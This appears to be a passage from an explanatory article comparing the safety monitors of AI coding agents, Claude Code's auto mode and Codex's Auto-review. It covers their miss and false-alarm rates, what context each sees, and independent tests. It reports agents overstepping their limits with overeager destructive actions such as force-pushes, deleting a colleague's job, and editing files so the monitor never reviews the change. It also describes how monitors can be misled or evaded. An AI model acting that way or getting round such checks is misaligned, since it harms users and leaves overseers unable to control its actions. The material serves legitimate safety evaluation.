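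The tool-calls-only version comes closest to an output-only monitor, although it also includes the agent's earlier calls. Its low miss rate is weak evidence of better judgement, because a classifier that is told to be cautious and doesn't know what the user asked for will block more of everything. For example, an agent might run a force-push, a command that overwrites the history of a shared repository, for a user who asked for it or for one who asked only for a tidier set of changes. The two cases look the same from the tool calls alone, so the classifier must either block a command the first user wanted or allow one the second user didn't ask for.

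### Results at launch

These are Anthropic's own figures.

| Test | Cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' real tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. Because dangerous actions are rare, most blocks may still be mistaken, but after a false alarm the agent usually has to retry only once.

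Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three because the cases came from real sessions. It is also the least certain, because about nine misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same cases, which may have lowered the measured miss rate. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or a later check flagged, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

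In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed code changes), which doesn't mention overwriting history. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

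The classifier made these errors by misreading context it had. A monitor that read only the tool calls would have no partly relevant approval to misread, which is consistent with the lower miss rate Anthropic saw with that input. But real consent can appear only in the user's words, so removing them would replace these misses with false alarms on requests users had made.

### When the classifier can't trace a job number

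The deployed classifier's input leaves out what Anthropic calls provenance, meaning where the agent got its information. If the user never mentioned abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in the cluster's list or made it up.

The classifier also can't tell whether the job being deleted belongs to the user. For example, two users might each say "cancel my job", and in both sessions the agent lists the jobs and then deletes abc123. In the first session, the list shows one job, which belongs to the user. In the second, it shows three, and abc123 belongs to a colleague. The classifier doesn't read the list, which is the only difference between the sessions, so it has to treat them alike. Blocking both deletions protects the colleague but makes the first user answer a needless question. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for resistance to prompt injection.

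An independent test suggests that the loss can be large when permitted and forbidden targets look alike. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests always made the intent clear but often left the exact target vague. A fixed rule set which targets the agent was allowed to touch, based on ticket number, owner and environment. Given these requests in auto mode, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged each action against the rule, and a human agreed with its judgment on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

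| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that skipped the classifier | 100% | 0% |

The classifier blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe actions it reviewed and 22 of the 69 safe ones. Because it blocked safe and unsafe actions at about the same rate, its verdicts were almost no help in telling which targets the user had authorised. Agents sometimes retried blocked commands, which added to the count of false alarms. Auto mode raised the share of tasks completed safely only from 29.7% to 32.8%.

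Ji and colleagues found that the classifier was more likely to flag commands with many targets than a precise command aimed at one wrong target. They suggest that it was responding to how sweeping an action looked instead of checking whether the user had authorised each target. That check would require information about the environment, such as who owns each job, which is in the tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. Some of its misses may therefore be unavoidable without those results. The test didn't include a classifier with access to them, so it can't show how many.

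The 93 file edits never reached the monitor, so giving it different context would not have helped. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder without review, and when the usual command for a task was missing, the agent often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects instead. For stored files, these edits made up 49 of the 78 unsafe actions that got through.

Ji and colleagues stress that the 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic collected cases from ordinary work. Their results come from one agent model in artificial environments and describe the system as of April 2026.

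### Adding facts about the environment

Anthropic later gave the classifier some of the missing information, but not the tool results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier rules about handling data and more information about the environment, including whether a repository is public and what state its files are in.

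These facts can settle cases that the classifier can't decide from the command alone. Uploading code to a repository is routine if the repository is private and belongs to the team, but may be a leak if it is public. The command `git reset --hard` discards changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history. It is harmless if there are no such changes, so the classifier now receives the repository's status before deciding.

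Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. That figure includes the attacks Apollo had shared, which Anthropic could use to tune the classifier. A separate set that Anthropic never had provides better evidence that the change helps with unfamiliar attacks. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false alarms, or how much of the gain came from the new facts and how much from the new rules. It also warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

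Facts of this kind are harder for an agent to distort than its own account of them, since software can check a repository's status directly. An agent could still try to change the facts themselves, for instance by redirecting the project to a different server. According to Anthropic's documentation from late 2026, the classifier trusts the servers the user had configured when the session began, but not any added or redirected during it. Anthropic's configuration guide also describes how organisations can specify which other repositories, storage locations and domains to trust.

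By then, auto mode had become the usual starting mode in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, and the default classifier was Claude Sonnet 5. The launch figures therefore describe an older system, which used Sonnet 4.6 without the added facts.

### The study of 1,053 testers

To justify making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with the human approval it replaces. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

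Given the same commands, the testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%) and auto mode blocked it in 937 (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which is where their help was most needed. They also became less careful during the session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

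The participants worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have clicked through requests more readily than they would at work. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, which could have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous. An overeager action comes from the user's own request and is harder to recognise, which may be one reason why auto mode did slightly better here than on the 52 real cases. The comparison doesn't measure false alarms, because every planted command was dangerous.

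Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The flagging could also have selected sessions differently in each mode.

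Both comparisons are with people who approve almost every permission request. By August, users were accepting 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Anthropic conceded at launch that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks each action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

### What Codex shows its reviewer

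OpenAI made a different choice for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. When an action would cross those limits, Auto-review, released in April 2026, can send the request to a second agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes what that second agent receives.

| Material | Claude Code's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
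|---|---|---|
| User messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's messages to the user | No | Yes |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Earlier tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones |
| Tool results | No | Relevant ones |
| Facts about the environment | Supplied by software | Can look them up, but rarely does |

Codex's reviewer may also read the agent's argument for the action, the kind of text that Claude Code strips out. *guardian initial feedback / tweaks*, a change by Charley Cunningham to Codex's open-source code, kept the agent's written justification in the action data and removed a second copy of it from the reviewer's input.

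With the tool results, the reviewer could check that abc123 came from the cluster's list and belongs to the user. But it also reads more text that could mislead it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and automated tools found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The paper gives no results for a reviewer without the agent's messages or the tool results, so it doesn't tell us whether OpenAI or Anthropic made the better choice about what to show the monitor.

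OpenAI reports that in an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injections. The prompt injection figure drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of those misses too minor to block.

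The 90.3% doesn't show that Codex's reviewer is better than a classifier that misses 17%, because OpenAI generated its overeager cases artificially, while Anthropic took its from real sessions. The monitors also review different actions, since Codex's reviewer never examines a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that Auto-review isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

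Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that gap comes from the models rather than their monitors. Without auto mode, an average of 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. With full access, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review was associated with a drop of about two thirds. Anthropic says the results are best read as a measurement of the underlying models, and notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

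### Harm that the command's text doesn't show

Willison (2026) discussed Anthropic's August announcement in a second post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubted that any version could stop a malicious package whose setup instructions look routine. In March, he had made a similar point about auto mode's default rules, which let the agent install packages the project already lists, even though an attacker may have tampered with one of them. He prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules.

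In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weakness in October. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. A monitor that reads only the request and the command can't tell the twins apart, so if it blocks a command in one, it should also block it in the other.

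With no monitor, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% with auto mode. Auto mode also blocked 3.9% of the tasks' safe counterparts. The researchers ran Claude Code's official software, but with another developer's model as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier. The result therefore reflects auto mode's rules and inputs more than the product Anthropic's customers use.

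Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container with no network access before deciding whether to allow it. Software records what happened and condenses it into a short report on changed files, attempted connections and access to passwords or keys. A model reads the report and either keeps the result or restores the container to its earlier state. They also varied how much of the conversation the model read, with and without the report.

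| What the model read | Harm, no report | Safe twins blocked, no report | Harm, with report | Safe twins blocked, with report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, giving the model the full dialogue reduced harm but led it to block more of the safe twins. With the report, the model did best when it read only the command and its effects. Harm then occurred in one of 102 tasks, compared with eight when the model also read the dialogue. This resembles Anthropic's finding that its classifier did worse when it read more of the transcript, although each task ran only once and the difference is seven tasks.

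The tasks suit a monitor that ignores the request, because no user in them wants the protected file deleted. Wu and colleagues point out that one user may ask for a deletion that would be a disaster for another, and that a report on effects can't distinguish those cases without the request. They also didn't test attackers who adapt to the method. A tool might wait until after the trial run to do damage, or put misleading text into the report.
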